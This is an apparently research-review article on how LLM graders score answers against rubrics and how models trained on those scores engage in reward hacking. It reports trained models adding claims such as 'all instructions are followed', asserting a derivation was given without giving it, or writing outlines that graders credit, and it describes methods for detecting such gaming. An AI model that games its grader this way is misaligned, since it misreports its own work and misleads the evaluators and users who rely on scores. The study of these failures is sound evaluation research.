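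Hosking and colleagues' study shows that people can agree while overlooking the same errors. In the first part, crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers considered good. In the second part, crowdworkers reported factual errors only about a fifth as often as the researchers did, even in answers with no special tone. An automated grader that missed the same errors would have matched the crowdworkers well.

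Nagl also points out that the grades of a grader who gives every script three points too many can still correlate perfectly with the correct grades. The extra points don't affect the ranking, but they can change who passes.

Human verdicts are very useful when only the automated grader has a bias, as in the 2024 study of doubt and certainty and in HUB-J. When people and models may share a preference, as they may for bold text, researchers need another method, such as editing the answers.

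### When people are right to prefer a layout

People may have good reason to prefer a well-presented answer. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) asked people to compare scientific texts with versions a language model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the model's versions, most strongly for clarity and excitement, though they still preferred a substantial share of the originals. Many of the prompts included an explicit request for clarity, so the readers were probably noticing a real improvement. Someone who votes for the answer with bold text on Compar:IA may also have found what they needed sooner, and voters are asked only which answer they prefer. People can also be right to reward a useful last line, such as advice to call an ambulance for chest pain.

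Layout can make human verdicts on factual criteria more accurate. A tired grader may miss instructions for safety monitoring in the middle of a long paragraph, and a heading can prevent that mistake. The heading does harm only if it leads graders to accept an answer in which the instructions are missing or wrong. A study of human graders would therefore need to test headings both on answers that meet the criterion and on answers that don't. If headings produced more "met" verdicts only on answers that met the criterion, evaluators would have no reason to remove them. The authoritative tone in Hosking and colleagues' experiment is harder to defend, because it made people report fewer errors even though the authoritative answers contained more errors.

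## What happens when a model is trained against such a grader?

Developers also use rubric scores to train models, as Gunjal and colleagues did. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, a grader scores them against the rubric, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A one-off test covers only the cues that researchers thought of, but training reinforces anything the model writes that raises the score. The model also has many chances to find such a cue, since 600 steps with 4,096 answers each produce about 2.5 million graded answers. GRPO, a common training algorithm, can strongly reinforce even a cue that adds little to the score, because it divides each answer's difference from the group average by the spread of the group's scores. If seven of eight answers score 0.70 and the eighth scores 0.71 because of a boastful last line, GRPO reinforces the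 eighth as strongly as if it had scored 1.00. When a model raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure, researchers call it reward hacking.

### Early reports of self-praise

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using a reward based on the all-must-pass rule. Early in the experiments, the model began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers.

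Given a prompt for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class, the trained model added notes in parentheses after the jokes to explain which requirements they met. It then added a statement that it had followed the instructions, and revised and repeated the whole set. Given a prompt for a dragon-themed birthday invitation with only five exclamation marks, the model wrote an invitation, added a claim that it had used five, and then rewrote the invitation repeatedly.

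He et al. fine-tuned the grader on human verdicts, which raised its F1 score against those verdicts from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against verbose self-evaluation and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. They report that the extra criteria solved the problem, but they give examples, not counts. The invitation from the model trained with the better grader contains no self-evaluation, but it still doesn't follow the instructions, because it has ten exclamation marks instead of five.

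*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) is another early report. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites it and five other papers for failures including a bias toward length, self-praise and a flattering tone.

### Claims in place of content

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, measured how much such claims can add to a score. They compared two ways of preparing a small model before training it on rubric scores. Both use a larger model that sees the rubric as a teacher. In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes complete answers and the small model learns to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes the answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Both versions then trained against the same grader, Qwen3-32B, which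 returned true or false for each criterion without an explanation.

The table shows the results after 600 steps on RubricHub Science, a set of science questions with rubrics:

| | Fine-tuning first | Distillation first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged for claims of correctness or compliance | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after regrading the flagged answers | 0.404 | 0.889 |

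One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model that started with fine-tuning replied that it had presented the derivation and that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The grader gave this reply a perfect 1.000 and gave the other model's answer, which contained actual formulas, 0.648.

The researchers flagged answers by searching for keywords and phrases that mention the rubric or describe the answer's own correctness, structure, length or numerical requirements. This search misses empty answers that avoid such phrases. It can also flag complete answers that describe themselves, so the researchers had Qwen3-32B grade the flagged answers again. They instructed it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. They then removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only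 a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one.

The new verdicts lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it to 0.404. The search had flagged 3,082 of the 4,096 answers and the rest kept their scores, so the flagged answers lost 0.57 points on average. Since no score can exceed 1, their new average must be between 0.21 and 0.43. Many of them evidently still had some relevant content, but far less than their original scores indicated.

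The new prompt may also have been too strict with honest answers. The comparison between the two models can't rule this out, because only 1.7% of the second model's answers were regraded. In a separate evaluation, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer to a set of held-out questions. It was instructed to give an ordinary verdict and a second verdict that disregarded shortcuts, with exact quotations for a script to check. It was also instructed not to penalize headings or summaries, and not to deny credit for real content because of a boast elsewhere in the answer.

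Distillation also scored higher in this evaluation, but by a much smaller margin. Students with 7 billion parameters scored 0.815 when fine-tuned first and 0.829 when distilled first. Those with 3 billion scored 0.682 and 0.735. GPT-4o-mini was told to withdraw credit only when it was highly confident that it had found a shortcut, which may explain part of the difference between the two evaluations. The models may also have come from different points in training.

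Inflated scores can also stop a model from improving. At step 600, all eight answers from the model that started with fine-tuning got full marks for 41.2% of prompts. Training on the rubric score could not then favor any of those eight answers over the others.

Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that this model first learned the claims from the teacher's answers. The teacher had been prompted to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric. In another run, the researchers removed the request to maximize the score, and the model learned to write outlines instead of answers. Its reply to a question about why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation included instructions to provide an example and discuss performance, and the grader gave that reply 30 out of 30 points.

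After 896 steps, 42.6% of this model's answers had at least five bullet points that began with an instruction such as "Discuss" or "Provide". Some of these bullets could have been legitimate advice, so the researchers regraded these answers as well, and the average score fell from 0.677 to 0.362.

### How much new credit is wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied all mistaken credit, whatever its cause. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers against the same rubrics. The panel's grades were not used in training.

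Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = points for new credits that the whole panel rejects ÷ points for all new credits

If the grader newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects only the one worth 3, the rate is 3 out of 10 points, or 30%. If only two panel members reject that criterion, the rate is zero.

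| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate covers only new credit, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the whole score is false. The rate can also rise simply because the model runs out of real improvements. But the medical model trained with the weak grader did eventually get worse on HealthBench, an outside test. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the weak grader's scores kept rising. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.316 by step 450. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

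The panel can be wrong too. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its unanimous rejections had a macro-F1 of about 0.80. GPT-OSS-120B did as well on its own, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. Some of the mistakes attributed to the strong grader may therefore be the panel's. The contrast between the two training graders is more convincing, although the researchers trained only one model for each combination.

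### Three kinds of grading error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each mistake in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The table illustrates each type with an answer about insulin:

| Error | Share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the signs of low blood sugar and how to treat it, but the answer gives only the signs. |
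| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning that doses may change, but the answer only recommends regular appointments. |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | The criterion asks how often to check blood sugar, but the answer only says that monitoring matters. |

The most common form of partial satisfaction, in which the answer met only one of two joint requirements, accounted for 32.9% of all cases. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

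A weakness of the sorting is that GPT-5.4 was also on the panel and was prompted on the assumption that the training grader was wrong. It would therefore have given a reason even where the panel had made the mistake.

These types of mistake don't correspond directly to surface cues, but they suggest how a cue can mislead a grader. When a grader gives credit for a missing derivation because the answer includes a claim that it is there, the grader treats unstated content as stated. A heading that repeats a criterion's wording could lead to loose matching. The shares don't show how many mistakes came from such cues rather than from ordinary leniency about content.

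### A misreading grader or an incomplete rubric

The mistakes above come from graders misreading the answers, which a better grader can fix. But a better grader can't fix a rubric that omits something important, as with many of the clinical errors that Farrow and colleagues inserted. A score can then rise without real improvement even when the grader applies the rubric correctly.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model trained by the strong grader. When the panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

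| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that scores rose during training while answers got worse. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Less than 9% went to criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content.

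The share of disclaimer criteria that the answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase of any category. These criteria made up 8.4% of the weight but contributed about a fifth of the total gain. Yet the panel's safety rating without the rubric fell slightly, so the panel evidently didn't find that the added disclaimers made the answers safer overall.

The ratings without a rubric also depend on a prompt, in this case one with instructions for the panel to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. The trained model made more false claims, but it also made many more claims overall. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting more of the criteria that reward inclusion. Part of the drop in factual correctness may therefore be a penalty for length. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell only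 from 4.64 to 4.41.

Training on rubrics can make answers shorter. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 402 AdvancedIF prompts, holding back a fifth of them for validation. On the validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while the answers became a third shorter. AdvancedIF criteria check whether an answer follows specific instructions, including limits on length, so extra material probably raises the score less there than under a rubric that lists medical facts. These figures don't show whether the answers also improved in ways the rubric didn't measure.

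### Planting a bias in the grader

In ordinary training, researchers rarely know which of a grader's biases a model is exploiting, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL in which they plant a known bias. One grader scores the answer against the rubric, and a second checks whether it contains a chosen cue. The reward is then

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × cue

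where the cue is 1 if present and 0 if not. The researchers can follow the two parts separately, so they can see when the model starts to chase the bonus.

They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of tasks in following instructions. On each, they tried four cues: particular words, phrases of blessing, a fixed output format and self-praise. The model learned the cue in six of the eight runs:

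| Training data | Cue | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio shows whether the cue accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps, before the exploitation began. It is the odds of finding the cue in an answer with a rubric score above 0.5, divided by the odds of finding it in a worse answer. A ratio below 1 means the cue was more common in the worse answers.

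On both datasets, the model learned the cues with the highest ratios first. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that when a cue often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with the substance. Self-praise was initially more common in poor answers, so the model took much longer to learn to raise its score this way. A trial run of 400 steps probably wouldn't have revealed the problem on either dataset. There were only six runs, but the order within each dataset stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

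The model never learned to use blessings on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench in the time available, possibly because it seldom produced them there by chance. Its use of the format on VerInstruct increased only slowly. When the researchers asked the model for each cue directly, it produced the format correctly 66% of the time and the other three cues at least 95% of the time.

Self-praise was the most harmful cue. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted cue raised this to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Results were less consistent on Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers. The VerInstruct model trained to praise itself scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the one trained without a cue, but the HealthBench model trained to praise itself scored lower than its counterpart. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect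 that some of the learned habits earn higher scores from the Arena-Hard grader.

A bonus of 0.5 is much larger than most effects researchers have found for real closing sentences. CHERRL therefore shows how a model learns to use a cue that its grader rewards, but not how often real graders reward a cue so strongly.

The researchers also tested whether software could find the start of the exploitation without seeing the separate scores. An agent that compared answers from early and late in training found it in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed it in three of the six.

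### Changing the criteria during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to benchmark questions it had not trained on. On the medical questions, the model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On the science questions, its score from Sonnet fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The model's late answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of its late science answers reached the length limit.

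Yang and colleagues point out that if Sonnet were just a stricter grader, its scores would be lower throughout but would not fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. They acknowledge that Sonnet's errors might change as the answers change, but the empty templates make that less likely to explain the whole decline.

Part of the problem may be that generic criteria, such as "well-organized", recur in many rubrics. A model can satisfy such a criterion everywhere by opening each answer with a tidy list. To make this less profitable, the researchers removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. The table shows Sonnet's average score between steps 400 and 600:

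| Questions | No criteria removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

Removing criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half of them removed, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when the model trained on the full rubric.

Random removal works less well if several criteria repeat the same requirement. If three criteria repeat it and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. The researchers therefore also tried removing similar criteria together and report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over random removal.

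Most of these results come from a single training run per setting, and the one setting with repeated runs shows how much the scores can vary. When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on medical questions with half the criteria removed at random, one run scored 26.2% and the other 23.1%. The model trained on the full rubric scored 23.2%. The 3.1-point difference between identical settings is larger than the medical gain in the table, so that gain could be chance. The science gains of 6 to 7 points are less likely to be. Removing similar criteria together scored higher than random removal in the later pair of runs (25.9% to 23.1%) but lower in the earlier pair (25.1% to 26.2%).

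## How can a study separate surface from substance?

If a grader's verdict changes after an edit to a closing line or heading, the cue may have caused it, but so may the grader's inconsistency, a side effect of the editing, or a real change in content. To tell these apart, researchers can grade two versions of the same answer, grade good and bad content with and without the cue, remove the cue before grading, or adjust the scores afterward.

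### Two versions of one answer

A minimal pair is two versions of an answer that differ only in the feature under test. Suppose a researcher grades 300 answers that have no closing line, adds "Let me know if you'd like help with anything else" to each, and grades them again. On the second grading, 24 answers change from fail to pass and 9 from pass to fail.

Flip rate: (24 + 9) ÷ 300 = 11%

Net shift in the pass rate: (24 − 9) ÷ 300 = 5 percentage points

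The flip rate is hard to interpret by itself, because graders also change their verdicts on identical text. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four graders repeat the same judgments ten times at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%.

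If the grader in the example flips 7% of its verdicts on identical texts, regrading the 300 original answers would produce about 21 flips. Most of the 33 observed flips (11%) could then be noise. The 4-point difference between the two rates could also be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 8.6 points if the rates are independent.

The imbalance between the two directions still counts, because repeat noise doesn't favor either one. If an answer passes with probability p each time, the chance that it fails first and then passes is (1 − p)p. The chance that it passes first and then fails is p(1 − p), which is the same. If the closing line had no effect, the 33 flips should therefore split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

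(24 − 9)² ÷ (24 + 9) = 225 ÷ 33 ≈ 6.8

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 6.8 or more about 1% of the time. The closing line therefore probably raised the pass rate, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase is wide, from 1.3 to 8.7 points.

This reasoning works only if the researcher regrades all the answers. If half of the 300 answers failed at first and the researcher edited only those, noise alone would turn about 10 of them into passes, and no answers could flip the other way to show that noise was the cause. Tripathi and colleagues edited only the answer that the grader had ranked lower, so some of the flips they counted may have been noise.

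McNemar's test also assumes that the answers are independent. If six models each answered the same 50 prompts, one unusual prompt could cause six flips. The sample must also be large enough to contain flips. At an 11% flip rate, a test with ten items, like RAND's layout tests, would produce about one flip.

### A neutral sentence for comparison

A one-sided result still doesn't show what the grader reacted to. It may have become more lenient because of the offer of help, or simply because the answer had an extra sentence at the end. The researcher can check this with a sham edit, which adds a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place, such as "This reply concerns the question that you asked me above." If the sham edit causes 12 flips to pass and 11 to fail, the offer itself probably matters. If it causes 23 flips to pass and 10 to fail, almost any sentence would have had the same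 effect.

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, show that a meaningless edit can push verdicts in one direction. Four graders read 3,822 short responses to questions such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina. They decided whether each response favored one person, the other or stayed neutral. The researchers then added typing errors to about 30% of the words and had the responses graded again.

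When responses contained typing errors, Llama 3.1 8B changed 240 verdicts from neutral to favoring someone and only 2 the other way. Typing errors don't make a response more prejudiced, yet McNemar's test would show overwhelming evidence of an effect. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a grader has to understand the whole response to call it neutral but can pick a side from a fragment that survives the errors. GPT-5.4 was much steadier, with 30 changes in one direction and 24 in the other.

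The same study shows how a researcher could blame the wrong feature. One edit combined informal spellings with fillers such as "lol", and another replaced the fillers with particles such as "lah" and "yaar" from Singaporean and Indian English. Llama changed 10.6% of its verdicts after the first edit and 12.0% after the second. A researcher who tested only the second edit might have concluded that the grader was biased against those varieties of English, when most of the effect came from the informal spelling or the disruption in general.

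Ryu and colleagues made their responses from only 42 questions, each with 91 pairs of names, so they also counted the results by question. With several kinds of noise combined, Llama changed toward picking a side more often than away from it on 41 of the 42 questions, and equally often on the other. A study of rubric grading could also count flips by prompt.

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) compared cues with both a sham edit and repeat grading. The graders rated edited images, not text, from 1 to 10. Giving Gemini 3.5 the name of a model that had supposedly made the edit changed its rating for following the instruction by an average of 1.78 points, against a baseline of 1.75 from the sham edit. For Kimi K2.5, the name changed the rating by 0.29 points against a baseline of 0.27, while an irrelevant sticker changed it by 1.05. The name appeared to affect Gemini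 six times as much as Kimi, but neither figure was clearly above noise.

Stronger colors changed Gemini's rating by only 0.82 points, less than half as much as the sham edit, which suggests that the noise in its ratings varied between runs. Researchers should therefore grade the original, sham and edited versions together in random order.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses a textual version of this control to test whether details such as names affect a model's decisions. It compares each targeted change with 20 random word substitutions of the same length. It counts a case as a win if the targeted change flips the decision and the random ones do so less often on average, and it treats a win rate above 55% as evidence of systematic bias. This threshold is too strict for most purposes, because a cue that flipped 20% of decisions when random changes flipped none would have a win rate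 of only 20%. Subtracting the random flip rate from the targeted one would show the effect more clearly.

### Rewrites that change too much

When a language model rewrites an answer to change its tone or layout, it may also correct spelling, cut repetition or add a missing step. A higher score could come from any of these changes.

One solution is to change a surface cue without rewriting the answer. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses 400 pairs to test reactions to citations. Both versions in a pair contain the same facts, but only one has citation-like wrappers.

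Where rewriting is unavoidable, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose doing it twice. RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. Suppose an answer in plain prose contains a few typing errors, and a model first rewrites it with bullets and then rewrites that version as prose:

| Version | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original prose | Yes | 6.0 |
| First rewrite, with bullets | No | 6.8 |
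| Second rewrite, back to prose | No | 6.5 |

The first rewrite, which adds bullets, scores 0.8 points higher than the original, but the model also corrected the typing errors when it added them. The second rewrite removes the bullets. Neither rewrite contains errors, so the 0.3-point difference between them is a better estimate of the effect of bullets. RATE averages this second difference over many answers. If an answer started with bullets, RATE removes them, restores them, and compares the two rewrites.

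Reber and colleagues found signs that rewriting has side effects when they changed the sentiment of answers and then rewrote them to restore it. A reward model's scores did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting must have changed something else that affected the scores.

RATE gives an unbiased estimate if two conditions hold. First, the side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Correcting typing errors probably meets this condition, but changing layout may not. A model may drop words such as "because" and "unless" when it turns prose into bullets, and may add new connections when it turns bullets into prose. Second, the side effects and the feature under test must add separately to the score. If a grader rewards bullets only in error-free answers, the estimate will be wrong for answers with errors.

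The measured effect of bullets can also depend on whether a study adds them to answers that lack them or removes them from answers that have them. A model may use bullets mainly for lists of symptoms, where they help, and prose for explanations, where bullets don't help. Removing bullets would then lower scores more than adding them would raise scores.

Researchers also have to check that an edit preserved the content. Huang and colleagues used other models as checkers. They first tested these models on unchanged images, to see how often they raised false alarms, and on deliberately damaged images, to see whether they detected real harm. People then inspected 30 examples of each visual cue. A study of rubric grading could test its checkers on unchanged answers and on answers that lack a required fact.

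### Automated tests and searches

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, an automated test for 12 known biases in graders, including preferences for longer answers, for a particular emotional tone and for answers with invented citations. For biases that concern the answer itself, GPT-4o typically rewrites one of two answers to include the feature being tested, and CALM measures how often the grader keeps its verdict (the robustness rate). CALM also measures how often the grader gives the same verdict when it repeats a judgment without the edit (the consistency rate).

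In the example with 300 answers, the robustness rate would be 89% and the consistency rate 93%. Reporting only the robustness rate would overstate the effect of the closing line. Neither rate shows the direction of the flips, so a test like this also needs the separate counts for each direction, 24 and 9. CALM also can't find a bias that isn't on its list.

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for unlisted biases. BiasScope starts with seven known ones and works in rounds:

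1. A strong model rewrites the worse answer in each pair so that it includes one of the known features.
2. The grader chooses an answer and explains its choice. When it is wrong, it also explains its reasoning further.
3. The strong model reads these explanations, proposes new biases and merges duplicates.
4. BiasScope applies each new bias to another set of pairs, and adds it to the list if the grader's error rate rises.

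The biases the method found include a preference for unusual information and for answers that match the source's exact wording. Researchers are unlikely to think of every such feature themselves, so the method is useful for generating hypotheses.

BiasScope is less convincing as proof that each bias is real. It accepts a bias if the error rate rises at all, which would happen about half the time for a feature with no effect. It accepted 48 biases for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a grader that was already wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs and was therefore close to guessing, and 14 for Qwen3 8B. Errors rose by an average of 6.9 points across seven graders, but Lai and colleagues calculated this from the same pairs they had used to select the biases, which tends to inflate the estimate. Testing the accepted biases on new pairs would fix this.

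Length may explain much of the increase too. In a separate test, rewriting the worse answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to the length of the originals, the error rate fell to 27.9%. They correctly conclude that length is not the whole explanation, but most of the increase disappeared. Cutting off the end may have made the worse answers easier to reject, so the test could understate the other biases.

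The researchers also used BiasScope to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, keeping only rewritten pairs that Qwen3 32B judged wrongly whichever answer came first. GPT-4o chose the worse answer 74.7% of the time on this benchmark, so it fails on many of the same difficult cases. The figure does not measure how often GPT-4o makes mistakes in normal use.

### Good and bad answers, with and without the cue

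BiasScope edits only the worse answers, so it can find cues that raise the grades of bad answers but not cues that lower the grades of good ones. A two-by-two design tests for both. The researcher prepares a good and a bad version of each answer, then grades each version with and without the closing line.

The table shows three possible results, with the pass rate before and after the line is added:

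| Effect of the line | Good answers | Bad answers | Gap between good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues bad answers | 80% → 80% | 30% → 50% | 50 → 30 points |
| Sinks good answers | 80% → 60% | 30% → 30% | 50 → 30 points |
| Makes the grader more lenient | 80% → 90% | 30% → 40% | 50 → 50 points |

If half the answers are good, the first and third results both raise the overall pass rate from 55% to 65%, so a study has to measure the pass rates of good and bad answers separately to distinguish the two results. In the first, the grader has become worse at recognizing quality. In the third, it recognizes quality as well as before but applies a lower standard.

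A researcher can make the bad versions by damaging good ones. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) created pairs by corrupting numbers, removing names, shuffling sentences or cutting off the end of an answer. It also made answers longer and worse by repeating sentences. Qwen 2.5 7B chose the padded version in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). These samples are small, and the comparisons in each language were based on the same ten original answers.

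Changing a number would be the best of these edits for testing closing lines because it leaves the layout and length almost unchanged. Cutting off the end could remove the closing line itself. The edit also has to damage something the rubric checks, because Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics often miss other errors.

The design has two practical limits. If 99% of good answers already pass, the line can't raise their pass rate noticeably, so we learn little from finding no increase. Comparing the line's effects on good and bad answers also needs a large sample. With 150 good and 150 bad answers, the confidence interval for the difference between the two effects is about twice as wide as the one for the overall effect, and making it equally narrow would take four times as many answers.

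### Removing the cue before grading

An evaluator can also remove layout and closing lines from all answers before grading them. This doesn't require an estimate of the cues' effects, and it treats every model the same way. If removing the layout moves model B ahead of model A, the ranking depends on layout. The reversal doesn't show which ranking is fairer, because the layout may have helped readers.

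The main danger in stripping formatting is removing substance with it. A list of grapefruit, alcohol and licorice is a warning under the heading "Foods to avoid", but without the heading it could look like a diet plan. Indentation affects the meaning of some code, and numbers may show the order of steps. A program that removes bold and bullet symbols but keeps the words avoids only some of these problems.

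Closing lines are harder to sort automatically. "Would you like a meal plan?" is usually a stock offer. "Does she take any other medicines?" looks similar, but a good doctor may ask it and a rubric may require it.

*MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system instructed to cut introductions, transitional filler and one-sentence section headings from its answers, but never doses, time limits or warning signs. The system was tested on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 benchmark of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians. Its answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters had an average rubric score of 0.68, compared with 0.47 for those under 2,000. The researchers attribute the lower score to missing content. The short answers may also have been for different kinds of questions, but the gap is a reason to check shortened answers carefully.

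To check whether stripping an answer also removed substance, someone who doesn't know the automated grader's verdicts can compare a sample of original and stripped answers and note every criterion whose correct verdict has changed. The evaluator can then exclude those criteria from the comparison or restore the missing text. If the correct verdict on a criterion stays the same but the grader's verdict changes, the layout or closing line probably affected the grader.

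### Adjusting scores for length and style

Statistical adjustment corrects the scores without changing the answers. An influential early version was the length-controlled win rate that Dubois and colleagues added to AlpacaEval 2 in 2024. In AlpacaEval 2, a grader compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The adjustment fits a regression that predicts the grader's choice from the model being tested, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length between the two answers. It then calculates how often the model would win if the lengths were equal.

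AlpacaEval's reference model is so old that its ranking of leading models is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the benchmark to study graders. Ayyagari used the unadjusted win rate in 2026 because the length adjustment changes the overall result, not individual verdicts.

Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for one of two anonymous answers, introduced a similar method called style control in August 2024. The method adds the differences between the two answers in length, headings, lists and bold text to the regression behind the site's ranking. The site, now called Arena, later made the adjusted ranking its default.

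HealthBench Professional uses a simpler formula for answers graded against a rubric. Heo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, give it as

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

where s is the original score on a scale from 0 to 1, length is the number of characters in the final answer, and c is 0.0000294. An answer of 3,000 characters therefore loses 2.94 points out of 100, and one of 1,000 characters gains as much. For HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original benchmark, c is 0.0000784, so the same difference in length costs 7.84 points.

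The adjustment can change the ranking. The table shows scores for KMed-31B, a medical model trained partly on rubric rewards, and three other models, all answering without extended reasoning:

| Model | Hard, original | Hard, adjusted | Professional, original | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 50.20 | 43.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 62.36 | 59.08 |
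| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 67.94 | 57.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.95 | 18.50 | 37.92 | 34.17 |

KMed-31B falls from first to third on HealthBench Hard. Heo and colleagues calculate that its answers there averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Claude Opus 5.

A straight-line penalty for length can also produce odd results at the extremes. A version of the model that Heo and colleagues trained with a separate verdict on each criterion scored 56.19 on HealthBench Hard before adjustment but 3.82 afterward, because its answers were so long. A blank answer would score 15.68 under the same formula. Few evaluators would agree that a blank answer is better than one that earned more than half the points.

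### When an adjustment removes real quality

Suppose a grader ignores length. Model A's answers meet eight of ten criteria in 3,000 characters, and model B's meet six in 2,000. In a regression across these answers, each additional 1,000 characters would be associated with meeting two more criteria. Adjusting for length would then make the models look equal, even though A's answers contain more of what the rubric requires and the grader had no length bias to correct.

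Rubrics make this likely because most criteria reward an answer for including particular content. Across 4,000 answers from different stages of training, Mahmoud and colleagues found a strong correlation between an answer's length and the share of these criteria it met. Length had almost no relationship with criteria that check for the absence of a fault. The evidence is correlational, but it is what one would expect if longer answers simply cover more points.

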